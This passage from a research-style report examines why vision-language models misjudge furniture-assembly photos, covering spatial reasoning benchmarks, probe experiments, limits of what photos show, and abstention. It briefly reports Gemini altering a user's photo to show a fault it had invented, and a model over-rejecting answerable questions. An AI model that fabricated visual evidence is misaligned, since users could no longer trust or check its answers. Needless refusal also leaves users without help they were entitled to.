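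When Jeung and colleagues only replaced words with synonyms, GPT-5.1 judged 15% of the recordings a success under some wordings and a failure under others. The share was 30% when they turned descriptions of an action into descriptions of its goal, or the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more consistent, at 5% and 16%. Because only the wording changed, these results show that wording can cause a wrong verdict. But the rewordings were neutral, so the results don't show which kinds of wording lead to approval. *GridWM-Judge* describes a similar sensitivity to harmless rewording when models judge success in simple simulated worlds.

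### When the user asks for a fault

A user can also presume too much by assuming that a photo shows a fault. *'I don't understand how this happens'* (Collins, TechRadar, December 2026) describes a case in which someone gave Google's Gemini a photo of a broken dryer and asked it to draw an arrow to the fault. Gemini edited a broken wire into the photo.

Gemini was right that the dryer was broken but misidentified the fault. This is worse in one respect than an ordinary false alarm, because someone who is told that a panel is backwards can usually check the photo and disagree, but here Gemini had changed the photo to match its answer. A single case can't establish why this happened. The request presumed a visible fault, but it also asked for an edited picture, and software that redraws a photo can introduce details for other reasons.

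*PVFH-Bench* (2026) offers better evidence about the presumption itself, from questions about objects that aren't in the image. When asked about the position of a licence plate that wasn't there, a model considered whether nearby signs could be the plate, then gave a left-or-right answer. In another example, a model hedged about whether an object was a newspaper or a large magazine, then used the uncertain match to support the false premise. The same thing could happen if a model were asked "Which panel is backwards?" about a correctly assembled bookcase. It might pick the panel that looked most suspicious and explain what was supposedly wrong with it.

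Wording that presumes a fault probably produces false alarms, but these examples come from selected reasoning traces about missing objects, so they can't show how often this happens with task photos. There is also little reason to expect the effect to equal that of wording that presumes success. When a builder says a faulty bookcase is right, the wording and the model's expectation of a normal bookcase both favour approval, but when a builder says a correct bookcase is wrong, the two conflict. However, "What did I do wrong?" practically requires the model to name a fault, whereas "Did I do this right?" allows either answer, so a fair comparison would pair the first question with "I've done this right, haven't I?"

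A direct test would show a model photos of correct and incorrect builds of the same furniture and ask about each in three ways: neutrally, as if the build were right, and as if it were wrong. Comparing the answers with those to the neutral question would show how many false confirmations of incorrect builds come from assuming the build is right, and how many false alarms about correct builds come from assuming it is wrong.

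## Why is the arrangement of objects hard to read from an image?

Vision-language models name the objects in a photo far more reliably than they judge how those objects are arranged. Many assembly mistakes change only the arrangement. For example, a manual may show an L-shaped shelf bracket with one arm under the shelf and the other pointing down, flat against the wall. If the builder installs the bracket upside down, the wall arm points up instead.

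If a shelf bracket is mounted upside down, the only change is that its wall arm is above the shelf instead of below it. The visible objects are the same as in the correct setup: a wall, a shelf, a bracket and two screws. The attachments are also the same, because the screws still hold the bracket to the wall and the shelf still rests on the bracket. A model that only recognises the objects therefore has no basis for rejecting the upside-down setup.

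### Early tests of spatial relations

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, built a test in which only the spatial relation between two objects changes. They photographed pairs of household objects in four positions each, such as a mug in front of, behind, left of and right of a plate, and kept the camera and lighting as constant as they could. For each of the 820 photos, a model chose between four captions that differed only in the preposition. Guessing would get 25% right, and people made no errors on a sample of 100. The best of the 18 models, BLIP-VQA, got 47.8%.

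The researchers also tested colour. They edited some of the photos to make the object red, yellow, green or blue, and wrote four captions that differed only in the colour word. Four versions of CLIP matched every photo to the right colour but averaged only 31% on prepositions, so the test format does not explain the low preposition score.

Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, discuss this mug-and-plate test and ask whether models at least answer consistently. They generated 4,032 images of two objects side by side on a table and tested three models, each of which could name at least 96% of the objects. Scores for left and right depended heavily on how the question was asked. Llama 3.2 was right 98% of the time when asked whether the blender was to the left or to the right of the cupcake, but 26% of the time when it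 had to fill in both blanks in "The [blank] is to the left of the [blank]". It filled in the blanks correctly 96% of the time when given a written description of the scene instead of the image, so it could handle the word "left" but often failed to tell from the image which object was on the left.

The three models also judged true statements (88% correct) better than false ones (66%). They accepted about a third of the false statements about where things are, which is a simple form of false confirmation. InstructBLIP, the weakest model, called about three quarters of the statements true whether they were or not.

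Distance and height were harder still. *Understanding Depth and Height Perception in Large Visual-Language Models* (Azad, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on computer-generated images of shapes and stacked blocks. The models had to pick the correct order from nearest to farthest, or from shortest to tallest. GPT-4o had the best average, 34.7%, compared with 90.8% for people. On the three-dimensional images, it got 52% of the distance questions right but only 25% of the height questions. Yet the models tested on a small set of basic questions about lines, shapes and simple positions all scored at least 86%.

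These results are now mostly of historical interest. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the mug-and-plate test as largely saturated, meaning that current models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Models have also improved at judging height, at least in simple forms. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on objects built from coloured blocks. The best model outperformed people at judging whether an object had a column above a given height. But models still struggle to combine many judgments into one exact description of an object. When they had to report the number of blocks of each colour using two opposite views, the best model got 7.2% of objects entirely right, compared with 93.3% for people.

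### Finding the object that doesn't fit

Someone building a bookcase might give a model a photo of it and a photo of the finished product taken from another angle. The parts will look different in the two photos, and the model must work out which differences come from the camera angle and which from a building mistake. Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026) tested models on a similar comparison in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*.

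The researchers started with realistic computer-generated rooms, each rendered from several camera positions. For each test item, they took three views of a room and chose an object visible in all of them. They erased the object from the second view, filled the gap with background, and pasted in the same object as it appears in the third view, keeping the place and size of the one they had erased. An edited chair still looks like a normal chair, but its angle is wrong for that camera position. The process automatically produced more than 10,000 pairs, and the researchers selected 615 of them by hand.

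The model receives the first view, with up to 26 objects labeled by letter, and the edited second view. It must give the letter of the object that cannot belong to the same unchanged scene. Guessing would be right 7.9% of the time. People scored 84.8%, while the best model, GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, scored 34.2%.

| Test items | People | GPT-5 (low effort) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (medium effort) | Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct |
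|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84.8% | 34.2% | 29.4% | 27.6% |
| Object close | 83.3% | 27.3% | 30.7% | 26.8% |
| Object at medium distance | 87.3% | 29.8% | 32.2% | 25.4% |
| Object far | 83.8% | 45.4% | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| Dark scene | 82.3% | 30.2% | 30.7% | 27.8% |
| Medium light | 85.4% | 36.6% | 32.7% | 32.2% |
| Bright scene | 86.8% | 35.6% | 24.9% | 22.9% |
| Implausible pose | 86.3% | 35.3% | 29.8% | 29.8% |
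| Plausible pose | 80.1% | 30.4% | 28.4% | 21.0% |

People scored above 80% on every row. They did worse on a few other splits, such as scenes with more than 20 labelled objects (78.5%) and pairs where the altered object was a table (66.7%).

Each distance or lighting group has about 205 pairs, so a gap of less than about nine points between two groups could be due to chance. GPT-5's advantage on far objects is larger than that. Distance strongly affected individual models, but not in a consistent direction. Of the 20 models and settings, ten did better on far objects, nine did worse and one tied. These full results don't support Khangaonkar and colleagues' statement that most models did substantially better on far objects than on close ones.

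The split by plausibility matters more for furniture. The researchers called a pose implausible if the pasted object was tilted by at least five degrees, like a chair with two legs in the air. People did better on these poses, as did all but one of the models and settings. A backwards panel or upside-down bracket is a plausible error because everything still stands level and looks stable.

Even 34% overstates how well the models could detect the inconsistency. When the researchers left the second view unedited, GPT-5 still chose the designated object 13.7% of the time, perhaps because models tend to pick the same kinds of objects that are suitable for editing. Qwen3-VL 4B chose the designated object 24.7% of the time with the inconsistency and 20.7% without it, so the inconsistency added only four points. Erasing an object and pasting it back unchanged didn't raise scores above those for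 the unedited view, so the models probably weren't succeeding by spotting traces of the editing.

More reasoning didn't help GPT-5, which scored 31.4% at medium effort and 30.2% at high effort. Models tended to fail on the same pairs but rarely chose the same wrong object, which looks more like guessing than a shared misreading of the scene.

The researchers also made 39,000 pairs from real photos and videos of places such as parks and gyms. GPT-5 scored 52.4% on a sample of these and Qwen3-VL 8B scored 57.7% on the full set, but guessing would score 18.4% because there are fewer objects to choose from.

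The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier. Scores on Epoch AI's furniture photos have risen so much since then that these results are a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra would do. The results do show that 2025 models could describe a room well and still miss that one object was at an impossible angle.

### What models learn from captions

One proposed cause is how developers train vision encoders. Many encoders come from CLIP or similar models, which learn from photos and captions collected from the web. Each round of training uses a large batch of photos and their captions, and adjusts the model so that each photo's vector moves closer to the vector of its own caption and further from the vectors of the other captions in the batch.

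During training, recognising the objects is enough to match most photos to their captions. The caption "A wooden shelf on a metal bracket" identifies its photo among thousands, whichever way up the bracket is. Orientation would matter only if the same batch contained a nearly identical photo with the bracket the other way up and a caption that mentioned the difference. That almost never happens, so training does little to make the encoder represent orientation.

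Evidence from CLIP's text encoder supports this account. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) measures how much information about colours and spatial relations a simple classifier can recover from a caption. A classifier given the caption's word counts scores 0.33 for colour and 0.37 for spatial relations. One given the vectors from one of CLIP's layers scores 0.31 for colour but only 0.07 for relations. If CLIP's encoding of a caption has largely lost the spatial relation, the image encoder can't learn much about it from matching photos to captions. This is indirect evidence about task photos, since the models that check them generally use an image encoder like CLIP's but a different language model.

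Captions also rarely describe how objects are arranged. Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images with captions, and found common spatial prepositions in only 0.2% of the captions. People who caption photos leave out what seems obvious and write "next to" where a test would need "to the left of". When they use a precise word, a model can often guess it without the image, as in "a house above water".

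The rarity of prepositions in captions does not seem to be the whole problem. Kamath and colleagues trained models on more captions with prepositions, and on pairs of captions with the preposition switched, but the models did not improve dramatically. Training on the comparison itself has worked better. Khangaonkar and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 4B on their inconsistent pairs, and its score on rooms not used in training rose from 24.7% to 69.2%.

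This shows that a small model can learn the task, but after training on thousands of pasted objects, it may do so partly by noticing the pasting. The checks for editing traces don't rule this out, because they used models without this training. Training on the pairs also raised scores by only one to two points on three other tests, which covered depth, point matching and multiple views. Ordinary training probably leaves out this kind of comparison, and practice on one version of it seems to carry over only weakly to others.

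### Detail and position in patches

Cutting an image into patches could lose fine detail, or it could lose track of where each patch belongs.

Image resolution limits how much detail a model receives about the bracket. If two metres of wall fill 1,000 pixels, a wall arm ten centimetres long covers 50 pixels, or between three and four patches of 14 pixels. Some models, including Qwen2.5-VL, merge each two-by-two block of patches into one vector, so the language model receives only about two vectors for the arm's length. Those vectors may still record which way the arm points, but there is little room for error. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), a study of visual illusions, lists low resolution as one possible reason models keep giving the same answer after someone changes the image.

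Small size can't explain the failures on Khangaonkar and colleagues' pairs, however. Each altered object filled 5% to 10% of the image, or roughly 200 to 400 patches at full size, so a model that misses a chair at an impossible angle has enough pixels showing the problem.

An encoder treats a patch in much the same way wherever it lies, apart from a position code that identifies its row and column. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much depends on this code. They left the pixels unchanged but gave each patch the column number it would have in a mirror image. In a grid with columns numbered 0 to 39, for example, a patch in column 3 received the number 36.

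In the main models from three families, this change alone produced the same answer as flipping the image on 84% to 93% of left-or-right questions. Some of these matches came from disruption, because on a question with two options, any disturbance that changes the answer produces the "flipped" one. But random rearrangements of the code changed 19 to 31 percentage points more answers when they reversed the order of the two objects than when they kept it, so the models were using the code to tell left from right.

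Changing the positions that the language model assigns to the same patches had almost no effect. So these models represent where patches are, but their information about left and right comes almost entirely from the encoder. The position code works for a large object that spans many patches, but for a bracket that fits into two or three, much of the evidence about its orientation is in the patches' content rather than their positions.

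A model that keeps track of patches can still attach the relation to the wrong object. Cui and colleagues found that in most of the remaining errors, the model gave the same relation whichever of the two objects the question was about. A model contradicts itself if it answers "left" both for the shelf relative to the bracket and for the bracket relative to the shelf.

### Whose left?

"Left" can mean the viewer's left or the object's left. In a photo of a car facing the camera, the car's left side is on the right of the picture. Kamath and colleagues found that web captions follow no single convention, so training data pairs the same word with opposite arrangements. Their test always used the viewer's left.

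This ambiguity matters for furniture because furniture has a front. In a manual, "the left side panel" usually means the panel on the left as seen from the front. If the builder photographs the bookcase from behind, that panel is on the right of the photo. Cui and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models default to the camera's point of view when a question doesn't specify one. A model that did so here would check the wrong panel.

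The ambiguity explains less about failures on simple scenes. Models still made mistakes about cupcakes and blenders, even though a cupcake has no left side of its own.

"In front" and "behind" can cause similar trouble. Liao and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's perspective. It answered 31% of front-or-back questions correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers replaced the photo with a grey rectangle, accuracy rose to 45%. The model was evidently using information in the photo but tended to reverse front and back. The researchers suspect it had learned a different convention for the two terms. Yet accuracy was still only 33% when they reworded the options as "closer" and "farther", so ambiguous wording can't be the whole explanation. The same model judged front and behind correctly in the mug-and-plate photos.

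### Distance in a flat picture

A single photo doesn't record distance directly, so a model has to infer it from cues such as size, overlap and vertical position. In photos taken at eye level, objects further away on the floor appear higher in the picture. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that models rely on this pattern even when it gives the wrong answer.

Researchers divided the questions in existing tests into those where the farther object was higher in the picture and those where it was lower. On one test, EmbSpatial-Bench, the large open-weight model Qwen3-VL-235B got 73% of the first group right and 42% of the second. On another, it got 98% and 91%. Overall scores understate this weakness because the farther object is usually higher in photos. In EmbSpatial-Bench, it was higher in 81% of the distance questions and lower in only 11%.

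More spatial training didn't reliably remove this tendency. After training on two million examples, one small model's gap nearly disappeared on one test, while another's grew from 22 to 37 points on EmbSpatial-Bench.

In photos of assembly, an object that appears higher in the picture is often no further away. For example, the top shelf of a bookcase appears above the bottom shelf but is no further back. If a builder photographs parts laid out on the floor from directly above, height in the picture is unrelated to distance. If a bracket's wall arm stands a centimetre clear of the wall, a photo from the front gives only slight cues to the gap, such as a thin shadow.

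### Is the information missing or unused?

These causes fit two rival explanations. One is poor encoding, where the vectors that reach the language model don't contain the relation between objects, so the model can't recover it by reasoning. The other is poor use, where the model receives the relation but bases its answer on something else. Liu and colleagues found that encoders arranged diagrams and matching video segments in unrelated ways, which fits poor encoding but can't rule out poor use.

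Researchers look for encoded information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's internal vectors. *Parsing Visual Latents for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies that used probes to recover depth and other spatial information from vision encoders, but notes that these studies do not settle whether a vision-language model can use that information. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) proposes testing after the encoder, after the projector and in the final answer. A drop between two of these points would show where the information gets lost.

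Zou and Marttinen (2026) combined a probe with an intervention in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*. They made scenes in which the closer object was higher in the picture, so that the usual cue pointed to the wrong answer. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly identified the closer of two objects 42.8% of the time. A probe on the model's vectors for the two objects was right 99.0% of the time, which shows that the model contained the correct order even when its answer was wrong.

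A probe might still find information that plays no part in the answer, so the researchers strengthened the signal to see whether the answer changed. They averaged the vectors for each object to get *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, and used the probe to find a direction *v* along which the difference between the two shows which object is closer:

*z* = *v* · (*c*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>)

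A positive *z* means that A is closer. The intervention then pushed the two objects' vectors further apart along *v*, in the direction given by the sign of *z*. It did not use the correct answer, so it could only amplify what the model had already encoded.

| Model | Computer-generated scenes: before | After | Real photos: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8% | 71.4% | 75.0% | 80.6% |
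| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.0% | 84.4% | 69.4% | 77.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4% | 47.0% | 46.5% | 61.8% |
| InternVL3-38B | 24.2% | 32.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.8% | 57.0% | 52.8% | 47.2% |

*Accuracy when height in the picture points to the wrong object.*

The large gains for Qwen and LLaVA are strong evidence that these models make poor use of a signal that a probe can detect. The results for InternVL3-38B and Gemma are less clear. Gemma got worse on real photos, so a model can't always use such a signal.

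Liao and colleagues show why such experiments also need a blank image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe could tell above from below 94% of the time, although the model's own answers were right only 59% of the time. Strengthening the signal the probe had found raised the model's accuracy to 79%, but the gain was almost as large when a grey rectangle replaced the photo. The probe had picked up the model's tendency to answer "above" rather than unused knowledge about the photo. Zou and Marttinen's probe passed a similar check. Its accuracy on real photos fell from 83% to 40% when they replaced the image with grey.

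The study of coloured blocks also suggests that the language model makes poor use of the visual information it receives. A probe recovered the exact count of every colour for 65.0% of objects from the vectors entering Qwen3.5-27B's language model, but Qwen3.5-27B itself answered correctly for only 3.0%. When the researchers trained only the language model on 800 examples, leaving the vision encoder unchanged, the score rose to 68.6%. The encoder must already have been supplying the information for most of those objects.

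The prompt can affect whether encoded information reaches the answer. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, shifted a model's internal vectors for an object towards another quarter of the picture and checked whether its answer about the object's position changed to match. In eight of ten models, the shift had almost no immediate effect on the chosen answer when the prompt said "Let's think step by step". It affected the answer in all ten when the prompt asked the model to describe where it saw the object. In some models the information still reached the answer by a later route, so the step-by-step prompt hadn't erased it.

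For coarse relations, such as which of two objects is closer, the evidence therefore better supports the explanation that open-weight models use visual information poorly than that they fail to encode it. This may not hold for the bracket, because the experiments used whole objects or clearly visible blocks. When an arm covers four patches, information about its orientation could be lost before it reaches the language model.

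The same method could show whether the model fails to encode an object's orientation or fails to use what it encodes. Researchers would photograph many brackets at several sizes, half of them upside down, then train a probe on some designs and test it on others. If the probe failed on the encoder's output for photos that people could judge, the encoding would probably be at fault. If the probe succeeded on photos the model got wrong, failed when given a grey image, and strengthening the signal improved the model's answers, the fault would be in how the model uses the encoded information. The test requires access to a model's internal vectors, so outsiders can't run it on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

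## What can a photo not show?

In the probe experiments, the model failed to use evidence that was in the picture, but some pictures don't contain the evidence at all. If a builder photographs a finished bookcase and asks whether the shelf screws are tight, a screw that is a quarter turn loose may look exactly like a tight one.

A model can give a wrong answer because it misreads a photo that shows the answer, or because the photo doesn't show the answer. If a correct setup and a faulty one would produce the same photo, no model can tell them apart from the photo. It can only rely on the base rate, which is the share of such photos in which the setup is faulty.

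A practical way to tell whether the model misread a photo or the photo shows too little is to ask careful people the same question. If they agree on the right answer and the model doesn't, the model misread the photo. If they can't tell either, the photo probably shows too little, although a model might notice something people overlook. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to computer-generated rooms in which one object partly hides another. They kept a question only if reviewers could work out the known answer from what was still visible.

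### What one view leaves open

Tightening a bolt stretches it slightly, and the stretched bolt clamps the parts together with a force called preload. In *PreForceVision*, Afifi, Rappenecker and colleagues (2026) note that preload isn't directly visible, and that a bolt can lose enough of it to matter before the bolt visibly turns or a gap opens. They looked for a trace of preload on the head of a steel bolt with a 16-millimetre thread. In a simulation at close to the bolt's maximum load, the middle of the head sank by about 12 micrometres, and a 3D scanner measured a dip of 10 to 20 micrometres on a real bolt. The head is 24 millimetres across, so even if it spanned 1,000 pixels in a photo, each pixel would cover 24 micrometres, which is more than the depth of the dip. They warn that an ordinary or smartphone image may not capture it.

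Some looseness is easy to see. *A Multi-Camera Vision-Based Approach for Fine-Grained Assembly Quality Control* (2025) describes an inspection system that photographs screws and bolts from several angles. The system scored 0.995 out of 1 for locating them and labelling their condition. However, a camera system can only learn visible signs, such as a head raised above the surface. Such a sign can prove that a screw is loose, but its absence from a photo doesn't prove that the screw is tight.

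A clip or connector that stops half a millimetre short of locking can also look closed. *A Coordinated Dual-Arm Framework for Delicate Snap-Fit Assemblies* (2025) compares signals that might be used to detect when a clip locks as a robot presses it in. The effort in the robot's joints and the force in the pushing direction gave F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.87. A person pressing in a clip feels similar forces when it gives way, but a photo taken afterwards doesn't record them.

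Assembling an object also hides some of its parts. Closing the joint between two bookcase panels covers the wooden dowels that align them, and the joint may look the same with a dowel missing.

Whether a photo can show an object's size depends on the cues in it. Zhang and colleagues moved the camera towards one of two similar objects, so that objects of equal size looked different or the smaller one looked larger. They note that perspective cues can still reveal the true sizes, so such a photo may mislead but still contain enough information to compare them. Models tended to judge size by how large the objects looked. GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers about which object was larger for 30 of 35 pairs in real photos taken from different viewpoints. A close-up of a single screw with nothing of known size beside it can't show whether the screw is 30 or 35 millimetres long.

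A photo also can't show what the builder did earlier, such as whether they put glue in the dowel holes. The final frame of a robot recording can leave out useful history too. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, Chen's model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 78% of the time when it saw only the final frame, and 89% when it saw ten frames and the last image from any other cameras.

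### What a robot's joints and a camera reveal

*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) measured how much evidence of failure two sources contain. Bedi simulated a two-armed robot that tried either to transfer a cube or to insert a peg into a socket. Small random changes to the object's position, angle and friction made some attempts fail. A simple check based on the robot's joint sensors then classified each attempt as a success or a failure. For each task, Bedi kept 500 attempts that had passed this check. The simulator's record of where the objects ended up showed that 238 of the transfers and 159 of the insertions had failed.

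Bedi trained two kinds of small classifier to find these failures. One received 39 statistics about how fast the arms' joints moved during the attempt. The other received three numbers from the final camera image: the object's horizontal and vertical positions and the area it covered. The results come from 150 test attempts per task.

| Task | Evidence | Failures caught | Successes accepted | Balanced accuracy |
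|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint sensors | 97% | 97% | 0.97 |
| Cube transfer | Camera | 99% | 99% | 0.99 |
| Peg insertion | Joint sensors | 65% | 81% | 0.73 |
| Peg insertion | Camera | 94% | 99% | 0.96 |

Failed transfers changed the load on the arm, which changed how its joints moved. Failed insertions affected the joint movements less. The percentages imply that the insertion test included 48 failures. Detection from joint data missed 17 of them, and detection from the camera missed three.

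The joint results would probably be worse on a real robot. Bedi added no sensor noise, and in the transfer task some of the differences between successes and failures were around one part in a thousand, which noise would hide. In the insertion task, the scripted controller steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's path revealed information that another controller might not have had. Each task also had only one or two kinds of failure, and Bedi ran the experiment with a single random seed.

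The object was also easy to detect, because a simple colour filter could pick it out. The classifier received only the object's position and area, so it could catch only failures that changed one of these. A connector that stops half a millimetre short may barely change either. The 94% figure is therefore poor evidence about whether a phone photo can show that a connector is fully seated.

The method is more useful for real photos than the percentages are. If three numbers from an image can identify nearly all the failures, a vision-language model that approves those attempts has misread the evidence. Its approval would be a guess if neither people nor a trained classifier could beat chance. The near-chance scores that Navasardyan and colleagues found on contact-heavy assembly could come from misread evidence or from images that don't show enough, and a similar test of their camera views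 would help tell which.

### What a good answer includes

When a photo doesn't show enough to judge an object's state, a good answer makes that clear, specifies the missing evidence and includes a request for a particular view or test that would settle the question. For the shelf screws, the answer could be that the heads look flush, but a photo can't show whether they are tight, so the builder should try turning each one with a screwdriver.

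In *VB* (Tripathi, 2026), models decide whether a photo supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. They also give a reason, such as that something blocks the view or that the object is too dark or too far away. Tripathi links the reasons for uncertainty to remedies. A blocked view calls for moving the obstacle or the camera, and a distant object calls for a closer photo. A separate code covers properties that aren't visual, for which no camera position would help.

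| Builder's question | Why the photo may leave it open | What the model could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Are the screws tight? | A slightly loose screw looks tight | Try turning each screw |
| Is the clip locked? | The last half millimetre may not show | Press the clip, then pull gently |
| Are all the dowels in? | The closed joint hides them | A photo from before the joint was closed |
| Is this the 35 mm screw? | Nothing in view gives the scale | A photo of the screw beside a ruler |
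| Is there glue in the holes? | It happened before the photo | Ask the builder |

General advice is much less useful. *VIAssist* (2024) reports that GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, could recognise that the text on a street sign was out of view, but offered tips such as checking the edges of the viewfinder. A builder told to "take a clearer photo" of a closed joint could do so and still not see whether it contains a dowel.

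The model should also report what it can determine from the photo. If one screw head sticks out three millimetres from the panel, the model can call that a mistake without knowing whether the other screws are tight.

### Whether models abstain or ask

Models seldom decline to answer unless the prompt raises the possibility. He and Chen (2026) tested this in *From Knowing to Abstaining* with 300 questions about unedited photos. Half of the questions were unanswerable, usually because the relevant detail was too small or hidden. AI models wrote and screened the questions, and a person checked 100 of them and confirmed 93.

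When three closed models received only the photo and the question, they declined 16% of the unanswerable questions on average. When He and Chen asked the models whether a viewer could reliably answer from the image, they correctly answered no for 95% of these questions. But they also wrongly rejected more answerable questions, and the share they accepted fell from 98% to 68%.

The size of this trade-off varied between models. Under the second prompt, GPT-5.4-mini recognised 89% of the unanswerable questions and accepted 90% of the answerable ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised 99% but accepted only 38%, so it would often send a builder back for another photo when the first was good enough. These are all smaller models, and their companies' strongest models may behave differently.

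Zhang and colleagues included "Cannot determine" among the answers. When an obstacle hid almost all of an object needed to answer the question, GPT-4o chose this option 64% of the time, GPT-5.4 21% and GPT-5-mini 8%. Random guessing would have scored 23%. But GPT-4o also had the lowest accuracy of the eight models on answerable questions about these scenes, at 44%, so some of its "Cannot determine" answers were probably indiscriminate.

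Some models answer even without a photo. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B and two other models never refused a question when the image was missing. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 spatial reasoning questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions.

Some models are better at choosing a useful view than at detecting that they need one. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which of five views would best settle a question about size, it chose correctly 71% of the time. In another test, it started with a misleading view and passed if it either answered correctly or declined to answer and then chose the right view. It passed 29% of the time. In one comparison, adding a second view raised the share of correct size judgments from 25% to 51%, while adding a map of distances for the first view raised it to only 33%.

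*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 models would ask a person for help. In one part, blocks hid an object, and the model could guess what it was, say it didn't know, or ask the person to move the blocks and then look again. Models identified 98% of the objects in plain view but only 8% when they had to ask first, and GPT-5.2 identified none of the hidden objects.

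Frequent requests for help don't prove that a model can identify what it needs. De Min and colleagues replaced the useful requests with irrelevant ones, such as asking to rewind the video when the image was a sketch. One model chose these even more often than the useful ones, apparently because it chose any other option over "I don't know". With hints, models made more requests, but in 16% of cases they continued until they ran out of turns.

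Training can improve this if the reward for asking is smaller than the reward for a correct answer. Trained this way, one small model's accuracy across the benchmark rose from 11% to between 37% and 39%. When the two rewards were equal, the model asked so often that it rarely gave an answer.

### Why a benchmark needs a "cannot tell" label

Suppose a benchmark has 100 bookcase photos, and 40 of them don't show enough to decide between "correct" and "mistake". Models A and B both give the right answer for the other 60. On the 40 unclear photos, model A guesses and gets half right, while model B always answers "cannot tell". If the benchmark accepts only "correct" and "mistake", model A scores 80% and model B scores 60%. If the benchmark labels the 40 unclear photos "cannot tell", model A scores 60% and model B scores 100%.

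Robot and procedure benchmarks often lack a "can't tell" label. Storks and colleagues show a model one frame but take the answer from annotations of the whole video, so some frames may not contain the evidence for their label. Chen's labeller couldn't call 65 of 200 community robot videos a success or a failure, and Chen left these out of the scores. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) also count only attempts whose outcome someone could judge. Leaving out unclear cases avoids rewarding lucky guesses, but the scores then can't measure whether a model abstains when it should.

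Giving models an "Unknown" option isn't enough to make them use it well. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that some models rarely chose it, while others chose it far more often as the image got worse.

The scoring also has to make abstaining worthwhile. Tripathi gives 0.25 points for abstaining, nothing for a wrong answer, and points equal to the model's stated confidence for a right one. If a model has an even chance of being right, stating 50% confidence earns an expected 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 points, the same as abstaining. Stating 100% confidence earns an expected 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points, so the rule rewards overconfident guessing more than abstaining. The main score also includes no photos where abstaining is the right answer.

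A stricter measure, which *Dr. No* (2026) calls dual accuracy, uses pairs of questions. The model gets credit only if it answers the solvable question correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one, so a model that always answers or always abstains scores zero. However, the wording must not reveal which question is solvable. He and Chen found that on MM-UPD, a benchmark built from such pairs, a classifier without access to the images identified the answerable questions with about 90% accuracy. For task photos, a pair could use the same question about the same clip, with one photo close enough to show a gap and the other taken from across the room.

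People don't always agree on when a photo is insufficient. In *Right this way*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 26 people to review about 1,400 photos taken by blind users, each paired with a question that couldn't be answered from it. The reviewers agreed that moving the camera might help in 291 cases and probably wouldn't in 230, but they disagreed about most of the rest. A benchmark could record an object's true state separately from how many reviewers could identify that state from the photo. For example, someone who loosens a screw for a test photo knows that it is loose, even if nobody could tell from the photo.

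## How are test images with known mistakes made?

Researchers stage mistakes, for example by loosening a screw before photographing it. They also record people who make mistakes unintentionally, edit photos of correct work, and render faulty setups in simulation. Each method can leave clues that let a model answer correctly without examining the faulty part.

### Staged mistakes

Staging lets researchers choose the mistake, the camera angle and the number of examples, as Epoch AI's staff did when they fitted furniture parts backwards. But people stage only the mistakes they think of, and a part that someone reverses for a test may be easier to spot than one that a builder reversed without noticing.

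For *CaptainCook4D*, Peddi, Arya and colleagues (2023) had eight people cook from 24 recipes, sometimes with mistakes. Participants could improvise the mistakes, follow a prepared script with missing or reordered steps, or write their own script first. They didn't always do what they planned. One participant making cucumber raita made three errors on purpose and accidentally skipped the peeling. The person who made each recording labelled its errors and a second person checked the labels, so they had a chance to catch accidents like this.

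In *IndustReal*, Schoonbeek, Houben and colleagues (2023) produced some of the mistakes by giving participants faulty instructions. They recorded 27 people wearing camera headsets while assembling and modifying a 3D-printed toy car. Each person received correct instructions for some builds and faulty ones for others. Participants also made mistakes when the instructions were correct.

Schoonbeek and colleagues added spare washers, nuts, screws and pins so that leftover parts wouldn't reveal a mistake. If the desk held exactly the parts the car needs, a model could infer from a leftover washer that one was missing, without looking at the car. They also used a white desk, a white background and constant lighting. They considered this setup typical of industry, but it looks little like a living room.

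The surroundings can also reveal the answer. If researchers photograph every correct bookcase in the morning and every faulty one in the afternoon, a model trained on some of the photos can learn to classify the rest by the light.

### Natural mistakes

For *Assembly101*, Sener, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) captured real mistakes by recording 53 adults as they took apart and rebuilt toy vehicles. The participants had no instructions, only a picture of the finished toy. The researchers labelled 15.9% of the assembly actions as mistakes and 6.7% as corrections.

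With natural mistakes, researchers can't choose which faults occur or how many. *Assembly101* has about 60,000 labelled assembly actions, but this counts each action once per camera, for up to 12 cameras. The number of separate mistakes is closer to 800.

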